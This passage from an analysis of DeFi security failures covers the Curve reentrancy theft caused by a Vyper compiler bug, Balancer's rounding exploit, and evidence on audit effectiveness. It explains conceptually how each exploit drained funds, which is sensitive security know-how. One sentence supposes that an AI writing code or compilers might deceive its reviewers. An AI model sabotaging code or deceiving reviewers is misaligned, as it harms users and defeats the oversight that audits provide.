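Curve's developers wrote its pools, which had no hidden code, in Vyper, a language for Ethereum contracts designed to be simple and easy to audit. To use Vyper's built-in reentrancy lock, a developer writes `@nonreentrant` with a key above a function. Functions with the same key are supposed to share one lock. Curve's functions for adding and removing money shared a key, so nobody should have been able to call one while the other was running.

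The compiler gave each function its own lock instead. In outline, the bytecode of one pool did this:

```
add_liquidity:     fail if lock 0 is set; set lock 0; ...
remove_liquidity:  fail if lock 2 is set; set lock 2; ...
```

If `remove_liquidity` called an attacker's contract, the attacker couldn't call `remove_liquidity` again but could call `add_liquidity`, because lock 0 was still open.

Suppose a pool has 100 shares and 100 ether (real pools also held a second token). An attacker deposits 100 ether, gets 100 shares, and then starts to withdraw. The pool sends back the 100 ether before it cancels the shares, and the payment runs the attacker's code, which deposits the 100 ether again. Just before this second deposit, the pool has 100 ether but still counts 200 shares, so it prices each share at half an ether and gives the attacker 200 new ones. The withdrawal then finishes by cancelling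 the original 100. The pool now has 200 ether and 300 shares. The attacker holds 200 of those shares, worth 133 ether, and the other depositors have lost a third of their money.

The first theft, on 30 July 2023, followed this pattern with borrowed money. The attacker deposited 40,000 ether and received about 32,000 shares, then deposited the same amount again while the withdrawal was still running and received 82,000. The profit was 6,107 ether, worth about $11 million.

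By the end of the day, attackers had hit four pools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported the next day that losses were $52 million, and Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained* put the total at over $70 million. The amounts taken from each pool add up to about $62 million, including $5.4 million that an ethical hacker took and returned.

### How the compiler lost the shared lock

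The Vyper team's post-mortem, written with help from the audit firm Omniscia, traces the fault through several attempts to improve where the compiler stored its locks.

| Vyper version | What the compiler did with locks |
|---|---|
| 0.2.9 | Moved them closer to the contract's other data, to save space |
| 0.2.13 | Calculated their position incorrectly; the team withdrew this version |
| 0.2.14 | Tried to correct this, but a lock could still overlap with other data; the team withdrew this version too |
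| 0.2.15, 0.2.16, 0.3.0 | Kept locks apart from other data, but gave every function its own |
| 0.3.1 | Gave functions with the same key one shared lock again |

A user had found the problem in 0.2.14 because tests failed. In a vault written for the protocol Yearn, the lock and the management fee shared a position in storage. To fix this, the developers moved the code that assigned positions to another part of the compiler. As at Euler, the fix introduced a worse bug, because the developers dropped a check for whether a key already had a lock.

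The three faulty versions were current from 21 July to 30 November 2021. Vyper's developers had no test in which one locked function called another with the same key, although preventing such calls is the only reason to let functions share a key. Version 0.3.0 of the compiler could print a list of what it had stored where, but each new lock overwrote the previous entry for the same key. The list therefore looked correct, with one lock per key, except for unexplained gaps in the numbering.

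The gaps led to the fix because a developer saw them as wasted space. The developer described the change that removed them as addressing "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". By the end of 2021, a second change had completed the repair and added the missing test, which failed on the old versions. But nobody asked which live contracts had been compiled with those versions or warned their owners, and the pools remained open to attack for another twenty months.

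Many other contracts compiled with the three versions had broken locks but were in no danger. An attacker could profit only if one function called outside code before it had finished updating its records, and another function with the same key relied on those records. Curve's pools met both conditions because they paid out ether, which runs the recipient's code. In the example above, the broken lock wouldn't have mattered if `remove_liquidity` had cancelled the shares before paying. Finishing the records before calling outside code protects a contract against a faulty lock, but the Vyper team notes that developers can't always do this, because a function sometimes needs the result of the call to finish its records.

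After the first pool lost its money, a group of researchers translated the bytecode back into a readable form and saw that the two functions used different locks, according to Chen's *Vyper hack timeline*. They went from their first suspicions to a list of other vulnerable pools in just over two hours.

 It took them just over two hours to get from their first suspicions to a list of other vulnerable pools.

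They then faced the same dilemma OpenZeppelin had faced with TUSD, because any public warning would also reach thieves. The group kept quiet at first, but as rumours spread, it published the affected versions at about 16:00 UTC. Three hours later, someone emptied the largest remaining pool while researchers were still preparing to rescue its money. Chen estimates that another half hour could have saved $18 million. Unlike with TUSD, nobody could pause or alter the Curve pools.

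### Which check would have caught which fault

The Tornado Cash attacker could wait until voters had finished checking, so a test of the approved program would have found nothing wrong. The Curve pools' bytecode never changed after deployment, and nobody was trying to hide anything, so a suitable test would have exposed the fault at any time.

| Remedy | Tornado Cash | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Tie approval to a hash of the code | Stops the switch | No effect, since the bytecode never changed |
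| Rebuild the bytecode from source | Matches at the time of the vote | Matches, and reproduces the faulty locks |
| Test the compiled contract | The harmless version passes | Finds the fault if the test calls the second function |
| Use a verified compiler | No effect | Prevents the fault if the specification covers shared locks |

An accidental compiler bug is easier to find than a deliberate one only because nobody designed it to survive testing. A compiler developer who wanted to steal from Curve could have broken the reentrancy locks in the same way, and the pools' source code would have looked just as good. The risk of deliberate sabotage matters more if the code or the tools were written by an AI that may deceive its reviewers.

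### Tying approval to exact code

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. In practice, nobody can find two different programs with the same hash. A governance contract can therefore record the hash when someone submits a proposal and compare it again just before running the code:

```
propose(target):
    approved = hash(code at target)

execute(target):
    require hash(code at target) == approved
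    run the code at target
```

After the attack, Tornado Cash's developers wrote a patch like this. According to *Quick Review*, a short set of comments on the patch, the draft marked a changed proposal as executed without running it. The reviewer preferred to have the call fail and let the proposal expire. The developers report in *Governance upgrade to patch exploit* that they tested the patch against a public collection of contracts whose code can be replaced.

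The idea wasn't new. Reflexer's *DSPause* describes a timelock that stores each approved action as an address, the expected hash of the code there, the inputs and the earliest time at which it can run. If the code at the address has changed, the action fails. This check takes little computation and would have stopped the Tornado Cash attack even though no voter had noticed anything wrong.

A hash of the proposal alone does not cover the other contracts it calls. If one of those contracts is a proxy, hashing its code isn't enough either, because the address of its implementation is in its storage, not its code, and the hash is the same before and after an upgrade. An approval that fixed everything would have to cover the proposal's code, the code of every contract it calls, the storage entries that set each proxy's implementation, and the code of those implementations. Nobody can write this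 list in advance if the program calls addresses that users supply later.

A complete list also has a drawback. If the developers of one dependency upgrade it between the vote and the execution, the approval no longer holds and the token holders have to vote again, even if the upgrade was a harmless repair. This may not happen often. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) examined 32,186 proxies and found that only 583 (1.8%) had ever changed their implementation. The rate is likely to be higher for the contracts that proposals depend on, which are probably larger and more actively maintained than the average proxy. Even so, an occasional second vote seems reasonable for decisions that control a lot of money.

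A matching hash also doesn't show that voters understood what they approved. SoS-VO's *Malicious Code in Tornado Cash Governance Proposal Puts User Funds at Risk* reports that another Tornado Cash proposal contained hidden JavaScript, which sent users' deposit notes to a private server for nearly two months. The harmful code was in the proposal itself, so a hash would have matched.

### Trusting the compiler

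Voters usually read source code, while a hash on the blockchain identifies bytecode. A reproducible build links the two because the same source, settings and compiler version always produce the same bytecode. Etherscan and Sourcify depend on reproducible builds when they match source code to deployed contracts.

Such a comparison can miss wrong values in immutable variables, which a contract sets once during deployment. Ma and colleagues found that some matching services leave these values blank when they compile the source and then copy them from the deployed contract. The copied values match automatically, so the match is no evidence that they are right. If one of them is an administrator's address, the reader has to check it separately.

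A reproducible build would have falsely reassured Curve's users. Anyone who compiled a pool's source with the original version of Vyper would have got the same bytecode, with the same separate locks. Reading the bytecode could have revealed the locks, as it did for Chen's group, but that group knew something was wrong and roughly where to look. Auditors seem unlikely to read the bytecode of every contract just in case.

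Testing the compiled contract is more practical. A tester could have written a recipient contract that responds to a payment from `remove_liquidity` by calling `add_liquidity`, and checked that the second call failed. This would have tested whether the lock worked as written in the source, so the tester wouldn't have needed to suspect the compiler. The Vyper team now recommends testing both source and bytecode.

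A verified compiler comes with a proof that its bytecode does what the source code means. The proof requires an exact definition of what code in the language means, and in 2023 the Vyper team was still planning to write one. To rule out this fault, the definition would have had to include the rule that functions with the same key share a lock.

Chen doubts that formal verification is the right response to the Curve thefts, because a single ordinary test would have caught the bug and Vyper's compiler is fairly simple. He is right that the test would have taken the least work, but Vyper's developers hadn't written it. A definition of the language would have given them a list of things to test, even if they never proved anything.

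To protect contracts that are already on the blockchain, someone has to connect a known bug to the live contracts that contain it, because better tests and verified compilers don't repair existing contracts. Nobody did this in 2021. After the thefts, the Vyper team arranged for audit firms to review old compiler versions whose contracts still held large sums, and offered rewards for bugs in any version. It also changed how it handled bugs it already knew about. GitLab's *CVE-2024-32648* (2024) records a formal warning about another case in which Vyper versions before 0.3.0 failed to produce a lock. The bug had long been visible in the project's public list of issues, but the warning made it visible to automated tools. This time someone also searched the live contracts, and found none that were vulnerable.

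## Balancer, 2025: audits and correct proofs that did not cover the flaw

On 3 November 2025 an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange, by exploiting a multiplication that rounded down when it should have rounded up. The error was in Balancer's own code, which nobody had swapped and which the compiler had translated correctly. Four audit firms had reviewed parts of the code, and one of them had also proved that Balancer's pools could not issue unbacked shares. The proof was correct, and the pools issued no unbacked shares during the theft. Another of the four firms had reported the same rounding fault in a related kind of pool in 2021, but couldn't tell whether anyone could profit from it.

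### A pool for assets of similar value

Balancer opened in 2020 as an exchange whose pools could hold more than two tokens. In version 2 (v2), a contract called the Vault holds the tokens of every pool, and each pool has its own contract that calculates prices. People who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool, called Balancer Pool Tokens (BPT).

Some pools are for assets that should trade at a nearly fixed rate. An example is ether and wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards for helping to run the network. Uniswap's formula suits such a pair badly, because even a modest trade moves the price. Balancer used a formula from Curve instead. For a pool with $x$ units of one token and $y$ of another, it is

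$$4A(x+y)+D=4AD+\frac{D^3}{4xy}.$$

The setting $A$ controls how firmly the pool holds its price near one to one. $D$ is called the invariant because a swap should leave it unchanged apart from fees. When the two balances are equal, $D$ is their sum, and it drops below the sum as the pool becomes lopsided. If a trader asks for some of one token, the pool charges the amount of the other that keeps $D$ the same. $D$ also sets the price of a share, which BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) approximates as $D$ divided by the number of shares.

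The formula needs both balances in the same unit. Some tokens have a smallest unit of one millionth and others of $10^{-18}$, and one wstETH is worth more than one ether. The pool therefore multiplies each amount by a scaling factor before using the formula. The function `_upscale` does this and drops any fraction, because contracts calculate in whole numbers.

### Seventeen units

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, take their example from one of the attacker's transactions. `_upscale` multiplies 17 units by a scaling factor of about 1.0581 and rounds the product, 17.988, down to 17, losing about 5.5%. With 50 units the product is 52.907, and rounding down to 52 loses 1.7%. With 17 whole tokens, or $17 \times 10^{18}$ units, the loss is at most one unit in 18 quintillion, which is why nobody noticed the error in normal trading.

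The usual rule is to round in the pool's favour. When a trader asks for an exact amount, the pool should round that amount up before it calculates the charge. `_upscale` rounded it down, so the pool charged for slightly less than it sent.

The 5.5% loss understates the damage. The pool held only 18 units when the attacker took those 17. It scaled 18 to 19.05, rounded this down to 19, subtracted 17, and charged the price of leaving 2 units behind, when only 1 was left. A lopsided pool charges steeply for its last few units, so this error made the price much too low.

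Suppose the pool also holds 10,000 units of a second token, A, which needs no scaling. Set the formula's $A$ to 50 and ignore fees. The table shows what happens when the attacker takes 17 units of the scarce token, B, and then gives them back.

| Step | Token A in the pool | Token B in the pool | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 18 | 7,395 |
| Attacker pays 9,997 A for 17 B | 19,997 | 1 | 6,067 |
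| Attacker returns 17 B for 12,031 A | 7,966 | 18 | 6,121 |

The first swap should have cost 16,462 A. After the round trip, the attacker has gained 2,034 A, a fifth of what the pool had, and $D$ has fallen by 17%. Rounding 17.988 up to 18 would have made the first charge correct.

### How a nearly empty pool set the price of a full one

All of these amounts are tiny. Seventeen units of ether at this scale are worth less than a trillionth of a dollar. No pool holding real money would have had balances this low, so the attacker had to create them and then turn such tiny amounts into a large profit. Two features of Balancer made both steps possible.

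The first was that the pools under attack, called Composable Stable Pools, included their own shares among the tokens they traded. Anyone could swap shares for ether, just as they could swap wstETH for ether. The second was deferred settlement. Balancer's `batchSwap` function runs a list of swaps, and the Vault works out what the trader owes only at the end. During a batch, a trader can therefore spend shares they don't have, without taking out a flash loan, as long as they make up the shortfall before the batch ends.

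Suppose a pool has assets worth 1,000 ether and its depositors hold 1,000 shares, so each share is worth one ether.

1. The attacker sells the pool nearly 1,000 shares that they don't have, and takes out nearly all the assets. Only dust is left, and the pool's records show only a tiny number of shares still outstanding. A share is still worth one ether.
2. The attacker swaps the dust back and forth until $D$ has fallen by 90%. The number of shares hasn't changed, so the pool now prices a share at a tenth of an ether.
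3. The attacker buys back the nearly 1,000 shares they owe, for about 100 ether, and keeps about 900.

The depositors still have their 1,000 shares, but the pool now has only 100 ether to back them. The rounding errors themselves cost almost nothing, but they changed a price that the attacker then used for a very large purchase, which caused the loss.

BlockSec reconstructed one of the attacks, on Arbitrum. The attacker's contract did 25 rounds of three swaps. The first swap in each round brought a token's balance to one unit more than a chosen amount, the second took out the chosen amount, and the third swapped back. The chosen amount was 8, which should have scaled to 8.918. The contract simulated the swaps beforehand to find the best amounts. The third swap sometimes failed because the pool solves Curve's formula by successive approximation, which doesn't always reach an answer. When it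 failed, the contract tried again with nine-tenths of the amount.

*How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that the first transaction on Ethereum drained about $63 million from two pools while the attacker's contract was still being set up. The proceeds stayed in the attacker's account inside the Vault until a second transaction withdrew them. BlockSec thinks the attacker split the theft into two transactions to avoid detection.

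In the example above, a single swap lowers $D$ by 18%, so a test of one swap could have exposed the flaw if the tester had thought to try it on a nearly empty pool. Barda and colleagues instead blame testing that checks single operations and not the cumulative effect of many, and repetition did make the theft profitable.

### Four years of reviews

OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, a report on the first version, raised the general problem before v2 existed, in a finding titled "Rounding errors are not always in favor of the pool". The auditors graded it low severity because fees would normally exceed what the errors were worth. But they warned that in extreme cases attackers might profit, and might build bots to repeat the attack until a pool was empty. They recommended making every rounding error favour the pool, so that nobody would need to worry about attackers who split or batch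 their transactions.

Balancer's developers mostly followed this rule in v2 and knew that `_upscale` was an exception. They wrote in a code comment that the right direction to round depended on which side of the swap an amount was on, and that this was the only place where they rounded all amounts the same way, "as the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". They added that there would be no rounding error at all unless a new kind of pool used its own version of the function that supplied the scaling factor.

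This was true when the developers wrote it, because the factors adjusted only for decimal places. They were therefore whole numbers such as $10^{12}$, and multiplying by a whole number leaves no fraction to drop. On three later occasions, the developers did what they had warned about in the comment.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits v2, including the Vault, batch swaps and `_upscale` |
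| April 2021 | The security firm Trail of Bits reviews v2 and finds other rounding faults |
| 16 July 2021 | The developers override the scaling factors in a new kind of pool, the MetaStablePool, to include exchange rates |
| 23 August–10 September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits changes to the older stable pool and its mathematics |
| 1 September 2021 | The developers make the same override in Linear Pools |
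| 20 September 2021 | They make it in the pool later renamed the Composable Stable Pool |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reviews Linear Pools and reports the rounding fault, with "undetermined severity" |
| 2022 | Certora proves two properties of the stable pools |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits reviews Composable Stable Pools, but not the mathematics library they use |

An exchange rate such as 1.0581 is not a whole number, so the comment's exception applied to each override. But nothing in the code forced anyone writing an override to reconsider the rounding. Someone reading `_upscale` would have seen a warning about overrides that might not exist, and the override itself would have looked like a reasonable way to include exchange rates. Brener and colleagues report that a later version of the comment dropped the warning. Certora and BlockSec both quote the comment with the warning, so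 at least some versions kept it.

Trail of Bits came closest to finding the flaw. In April 2021 its fuzzer found several similar flaws, and its report that month included an appendix on managing rounding throughout the code. That October, its reviewers found a flaw in how Linear Pools used the math library for stable pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says they couldn't determine whether it was exploitable in those pools as Balancer had configured them. They recommended thorough fuzzing to check that every calculation rounded in the right direction. The firm now says the attacker used the same flaw against the Composable Stable Pools.

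The grade of "undetermined severity" was honest, because an error of one unit looks harmless, and showing otherwise takes the right pool, the right balances and a way to reach them. But somebody still had to work out how severe the flaw was, and a developer with high-severity findings to fix has little reason to start with an undetermined one. Uranium's auditors had made a more obvious mistake when they graded its fatal bug as low severity.

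The best chance to answer the question came eleven months later, when the same firm reviewed the pools that the attacker would eventually empty. By then, those pools combined fractional scaling factors with shares that people could trade inside the pool. But the review explicitly excluded the mathematics library. A reviewer could still have seen the faulty rounding, because it happened in the pool code before the library's calculations, but would have needed to study the library too to learn how a lost unit would affect $D$.

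OpenZeppelin is right that its audits covered none of the pools with the override. As with Euler's donation function, most of the dangerous code was added after an audit had finished or while auditors were reviewing other code. But the July override was five weeks old when OpenZeppelin's second audit began. The auditors had reviewed `_upscale` and its warning earlier that year. Searching the project for overrides would have taken minutes and found one, but it was outside the work Balancer had hired them to do.

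### What Certora had proved

Certora used its proving tool on the stable pools in 2022, together with manual review. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes two properties that it proved:

- The shares held by all users never add up to more than the total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Both properties are worth proving, because a contract that broke either one would let a thief create shares and redeem them. But the attacker didn't create any shares. In the example with 1,000 ether, the depositors have 1,000 shares both before and after the theft, and the supply matches both times, but afterwards those shares are claims on a much smaller pool.

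Certora calls the property it proved solvency, which is a weak guarantee for this kind of pool. The pool owes its depositors only a fraction of whatever it holds, so it can lose nearly everything and still meet its obligations. A bank with the same losses would be insolvent because it owes its customers fixed sums. The proofs ruled out shares with no backing, but they didn't limit how much of the backing could be lost through badly priced swaps.

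In hindsight Certora names two further properties that would have caught the flaw. The first is that swapping one token for another and back again should never yield more than the trader started with. The attacker in the table above breaks this rule by paying 9,997 A and getting 12,031 A back. The second is that no user's operation should lower the value of a share. If $S$ is the number of shares and a prime marks the values after the operation, the rule is

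$$\frac{D'}{S'}\geq\frac{D}{S}.$$

The first swap in the table breaks it, since $D$ falls from 7,395 to 6,067 and $S$ doesn't change.

It is less certain that Certora's prover would have found these violations in 2022, even if someone had written the rules down. To make the proofs manageable, Certora had abstracted the functions in the mathematics library, replacing each with a simpler stand-in and assuming only a few facts about it. This makes sense because the library repeats long calculations with division until the results settle, and a prover has to reason about every possible input. The exact value of $D$ probably didn't matter much for the two properties that Certora proved.

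The value of $D$ matters most for a rule about share prices. A stand-in that assumes swaps keep $D$ constant would describe a pool in which the theft is impossible. One that allows $D$ to take any value would produce false alarms, which the engineers would have to remove by adding assumptions. Certora says that the abstraction simplified the proofs but could hide small rounding errors that build up.

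Certora's later work on Balancer v3 shows the same difficulty. This time it proved a rule about round-trip swaps, but on a simplified pool. Where the calculations were too complex for an end-to-end proof, it added tests. Trail of Bits similarly suggests that developers aim their fuzzers at whatever the formal model leaves out. To catch the v2 flaw, such a fuzzer would have needed only to check the round-trip rule on pools with very small balances.

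Trail of Bits also argues that "rounding must favor the protocol" is no longer a sufficient rule, because errors can appear over several operations. That may be true in general, but at Balancer following the rule would have been enough. The developers knew the rule and had made an exception in one place.

### Copies of the theft

The security firm Hypernative's monitoring system detected strange swaps at 07:46 UTC, according to the timeline in Rekt's *Balancer*. The first copycat transaction came 53 minutes later. The attacker had put a helper contract on the blockchain to do the difficult arithmetic, and other thieves could use it as a guide. They mainly had to change the pool's address and the sender's address. BlockSec says the attacker built the helper from Balancer's own mathematics library and kept the style of Balancer's error messages.

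Public code let the first attacker study the pools, and then let others copy the attack without doing the same study. According to Rekt, copycats were still active a week later.

Other projects had copied the pools too. *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026) cites a count of 27 protocols that used v2's code. At least some of these had funded pools with the flaw. Beets, an exchange on the Sonic blockchain, lost about $3 million, and nearly $13 million was at risk at BEX, an exchange on Berachain. The four firms' audits of the original code applied to these copies as well, with the same gaps.

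Published losses range from $110 million to $128.6 million. On the day of the theft, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quoted an estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Barda and colleagues give $128.64 million, BlockSec more than $125 million and OpenZeppelin more than $120 million. Rekt could trace only about $111 million. It attributes $93.4 million to the main attacker, nearly all of it on Ethereum, and about $18 million to thefts elsewhere, including the money rescued at Berachain. Some of the other totals probably include thefts by copycats and on small networks that Rekt couldn't trace.

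### Which pools could stop

Balancer could still pause some of its pools but not others. Hypernative's system triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later it had frozen all the pausable pools of the newest type, version 6 of the Composable Stable Pool. Balancer also disabled the contract that created new pools of that type. According to ForkLog's summary of the developers' statement, this saved the version 6 pools from heavy losses.

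The attacker did most of the damage in version 5 pools. These pools also had a pause function, but it worked only for a limited period after launch, which had expired. The limit exists because anyone who can freeze a pool has power over other people's money, and an expiry date assures depositors that this power will end. The designers presumably expected any serious bug to appear within that period. This one had been in the code since 2021, and the pools became harder to protect once they could no longer be paused.

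Balancer's oldest pools cannot be paused. In August 2026 an attacker exploited a separate bug in Balancer's first version and took more than $200,000, Harrison reports. Balancer could only ask depositors to withdraw.

The people who ran some of the smaller blockchains tried to stop the thieves where Balancer couldn't. Berachain's validators, the operators who process its transactions, halted the network about two hours after the theft began, then used a hard fork to undo the attack. Polygon's validators refused to process the attacker's transactions, and Gnosis restricted transfers to other blockchains.

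Sonic tried to freeze the attacker's account by updating a contract with special powers over the blockchain's records. OpenZeppelin (2026) discusses this case in the context of bypassing such freezes. Rekt reports that the attacker moved the tokens with `permit`, a function that lets a token's owner sign a message authorising another account to spend them, so the frozen account didn't have to send a transaction itself. Nobody intervened at the blockchain level on Ethereum, where most of the money was.

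### What came back

Balancer's token holders had agreed in advance to pay a 10% bounty to anyone who rescued money during an attack and returned it. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, list about $3.86 million from such rescuers, over two-thirds of it from one anonymous person on Polygon. After the theft, Certora and Balancer also moved $4.1 million out of MetaStablePools, which had the same flaw but which nobody had yet attacked. Judging by the block numbers in the proposal, this rescue on Ethereum took place about nine days after the theft.

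StakeWise made the largest recovery, about $19.7 million. It issues two of the stolen tokens, and its keyholders could take them back from the attacker by an emergency decision. In total, roughly $40 million was recovered, including $12.9 million from Berachain, and most of it came back because someone had the power to override normal transfers.

Xeonus and 0xDanko proposed returning the rescued money only to depositors in the pools it came from. People in other pools got nothing from it, and several of them complained on Balancer's forum. To collect their money, depositors had to give up any legal claims against Balancer over the theft.

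After the theft, deposits fell from about $775 million to $300 million, then to around $150 million by the following spring, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Balancer Labs shuts down after $110 million hack*. In March 2026, the co-founder Fernando Martinelli announced that he would close Balancer Labs, the company that first developed the protocol. He wrote in *On the Future of Balancer* that the theft had created "real and ongoing legal exposure" and that the company had no source of revenue.

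He wanted the protocol to continue with a smaller team and lower costs. That September its chief executive, Marcus Hardt, proposed winding down the protocol as well and dividing its remaining $9 million among token holders. Hardt said that costs had fallen as planned but revenue hadn't grown, and that he had underestimated how long the theft would keep people away. By then deposits were $58 million, down from a peak of more than $3 billion in 2021.

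### The auditors' defence

Brener and colleagues defend audits. They say OpenZeppelin alone has found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before the code went live, and that prevented thefts don't make the news. In their view, Balancer's mistake was to buy separate reviews, each with its own scope, so that knowledge was lost as the code changed. They recommend keeping at least one firm on a long-term contract that covers the whole codebase and every change to it.

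The first part of this is fair, and Balancer's own history supports it. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 issues from six weeks of work on v3, including three that would have let someone drain the Vault. An attacker who found one of those three on the live system might have taken as much as the thief of 2025 did. Certora and Trail of Bits checked v3 after the theft and found that it didn't have the rounding flaw.

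The argument for long-term contracts is weaker, at least as an explanation of what went wrong. Certora had worked with Balancer for four years. Trail of Bits had reviewed v2 three times in 2021 and reported the fault, then returned in 2022 to review the pools where it turned out to matter. Continuity with both firms didn't help while each new job excluded its own list of files. A contract that covered everything might have worked better. But OpenZeppelin sells the long-term contracts it recommends, so its recommendation needs more support than one case where nobody had tried such a contract.

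Trail of Bits instead argues in its defence that the threat changed. In 2021 the biggest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty access controls, and few people besides the firm considered rounding a serious danger. The firm says it has since made its grading stricter. It rated Balancer's Linear Pools "Moderate", but would now rate code without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak".

This explains the decisions of 2021 better than it explains the lack of follow-up. A rounding flaw emptied the lending protocol Hundred Finance in 2023, and the same flaw led to one of the largest thefts of 2024, at Sonne Finance. Balancer itself lost about $1.2 million from another kind of v2 pool in September 2023, in an attack that its post-mortem called rate manipulation. Any of these thefts was a good reason to return to the question left open in 2021 and test every live pool that used `_upscale`, but nobody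 seems to have done so. By then Balancer may not have been able to repair or pause the older pools, but it could still have asked depositors to withdraw before the 2025 attack.

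## How often audited contracts are exploited, and whether audits help

Euler and Balancer had each paid for more reviews than most protocols get, and each lost more than $100 million. Many other victims had also been audited. CoinGecko, a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, counted 245 attacks on crypto platforms from January 2025 to July 2026, with losses of $3.63 billion. According to dev.ua's *Crypto platforms lost $3.63 billion due to cyberattacks*, 147 of the victims had been independently audited, and they lost over 88% of the money. Beyer, who works at the audit firm Oak Security, examined 218 attacks from January 2022 to March 2026 and counted 105 victims with at least one public audit.

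Numbers like these give only the share of hacked protocols that had been audited. To decide whether to buy an audit, a developer needs to know how often audited protocols are hacked compared with similar unaudited ones. People still often take such numbers as evidence that audits fail. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) puts prior audits under the heading "Trust signals that failed", although Hacken sells audits.

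### Why most victims can be audited even if audits work

Suppose there are 5,000 protocols and an audit halves each one's risk of being hacked. A thousand of the protocols are large, so they attract more thieves and can afford more audits. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Protocols | Number | Hacks | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, audited | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Large, unaudited | 100 | 20 | 20% |
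| Small, audited | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Small, unaudited | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| All audited | 1,900 | 100 | 5.3% |
| All unaudited | 3,100 | 80 | 2.6% |

Of the 180 hacked protocols, 100 had an audit. Protocol size, not harm from audits, explains why audited protocols are hacked at twice the rate of unaudited ones. Large protocols are hacked more often, and they make up nearly half of the audited group but only 3% of the unaudited one.

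With real data, even the misleading comparison in the last two rows is hard to make. If $s$ is the share of victims that had an audit and $a$ is the share of all protocols that had one, then the hack rate among audited protocols, divided by the rate among the others, is

$$\frac{s\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-s)}.$$

Sources disagree about what share of all protocols have been audited and what share of exploited ones had been. Landsman and colleagues found that 46% of the protocols in their sample had an audit before launch, while Hacken found an audit on record for only 26% of 1,427 projects with tokens on major exchanges. Among exploited projects, CoinGecko puts the audited share at 60%, but Beyer puts it at 29% (17 of 59) for 2025. Pairing each overall share with each share among exploited projects gives four very different estimates of how the exploit rate of audited projects compares with that of unaudited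 ones.

| | 46% of all protocols audited | 26% of all protocols audited |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of victims audited | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 29% of victims audited | 0.5 | 1.1 |

None of these is a proper estimate, because the sources cover different projects and periods. Audited protocols appear to be hacked half as often as others or four times as often, depending on which two figures are compared.

### What counts as having had an audit

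Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) lists 28 contract exploits, of which six hit audited projects and four hit unaudited ones. Hacken didn't know whether the other 18 projects had been audited, since a project may keep its audit private. The audited share could therefore be anything from 21% to 86%.

A project can also count as audited when the audit had nothing to do with the theft. In Beyer's data, audited victims lost about $1.67 billion in 2025. All victims other than the exchange Bybit lost $0.92 billion that year, so the audited victims must include Bybit, which lost $1.44 billion. The attackers had compromised Safe, a service that Bybit used to sign transactions, and Bybit's employees saw one transaction on their screens while they signed another. This theft accounts for a third of what Beyer's audited victims lost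 in more than four years.

Even after a theft, the people involved sometimes can't agree on what an audit covered. Qasse and colleagues describe a public argument over which code had been out of scope after Cork Protocol lost $12 million in 2025. Leaked documents from at least one of the audit firms didn't identify the version of the code or state the limits of the review.

### Comparing similar protocols

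Landsman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an audit from other differences between audited and unaudited protocols. They collected nearly 10,000 reports from more than a hundred audit firms and bounty programmes, and linked them to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 4% of the protocols were hacked within six months of launch.

Protocols were more likely to buy an audit before launch if they used an oracle (a service that supplies outside data such as prices), ran on several blockchains, had raised money from investors or had many followers on social media. Protocols with larger deposits on their first day were also more likely to have been audited. After famous thefts, new protocols that used oracles became about five percentage points more likely to hire a leading auditor.

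Some of the same traits were associated with hacks. Protocols with larger deposits and those that operated across blockchains suffered more hacks. This matches the invented example and supports the idea that riskier protocols buy more audits.

In the simplest comparison, which adjusted for size, oracles and other traits, audited protocols had about 35% higher odds of a hack than unaudited ones, though the evidence for a difference was weak. Landsman and colleagues think selection explains the higher odds, and compare it to finding more police stations in neighbourhoods with more crime. When they paired audited protocols with unaudited ones that had similar traits, the gap shrank to about 16%, which could easily be due to chance.

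This result is too uncertain to support the abstract's claim that audits do not reduce breaches on average. Judging by the standard error, the matched data are compatible with audited protocols having anywhere from 18% lower to 62% higher odds of a breach. That range is hard to reconcile with audits halving the risk, as in the invented example, unless the audited protocols were still riskier in ways the matching missed. They may well have been, because the data include no measure of how complicated a contract's logic is.

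Another test used an event that increased audits for reasons unrelated to any one protocol's risk. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. Landsman and colleagues expected this advice to put the most pressure on protocols whose token holders vote on decisions, and these did become about 11 percentage points more likely to get an audit. A drop in hacks among them would then have suggested that audits help, but the estimated effect on hacks was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

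### Whether better auditors or bounties help

More encouragingly, the study reports that audits by "top-tier" firms are associated with fewer hacks. It defines "top-tier" by market share, not by how many bugs a firm finds. Six firms qualify, including CertiK and Hacken but not OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits or Certora, which all reviewed Balancer.

The evidence for this claim is mixed. In the simplest comparison, clients of top-tier firms had more hacks than unaudited protocols. Among audited protocols, there was no clear difference in hacks between top-tier clients and the others after correcting for selection. The favourable result comes mainly from an analysis of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues argue that ChatGPT helped developers check their own code, so teams with public code repositories had less need of an expensive auditor. They found that these teams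 hired top-tier firms less often after the release, and they attribute the accompanying change in hacks to that decline.

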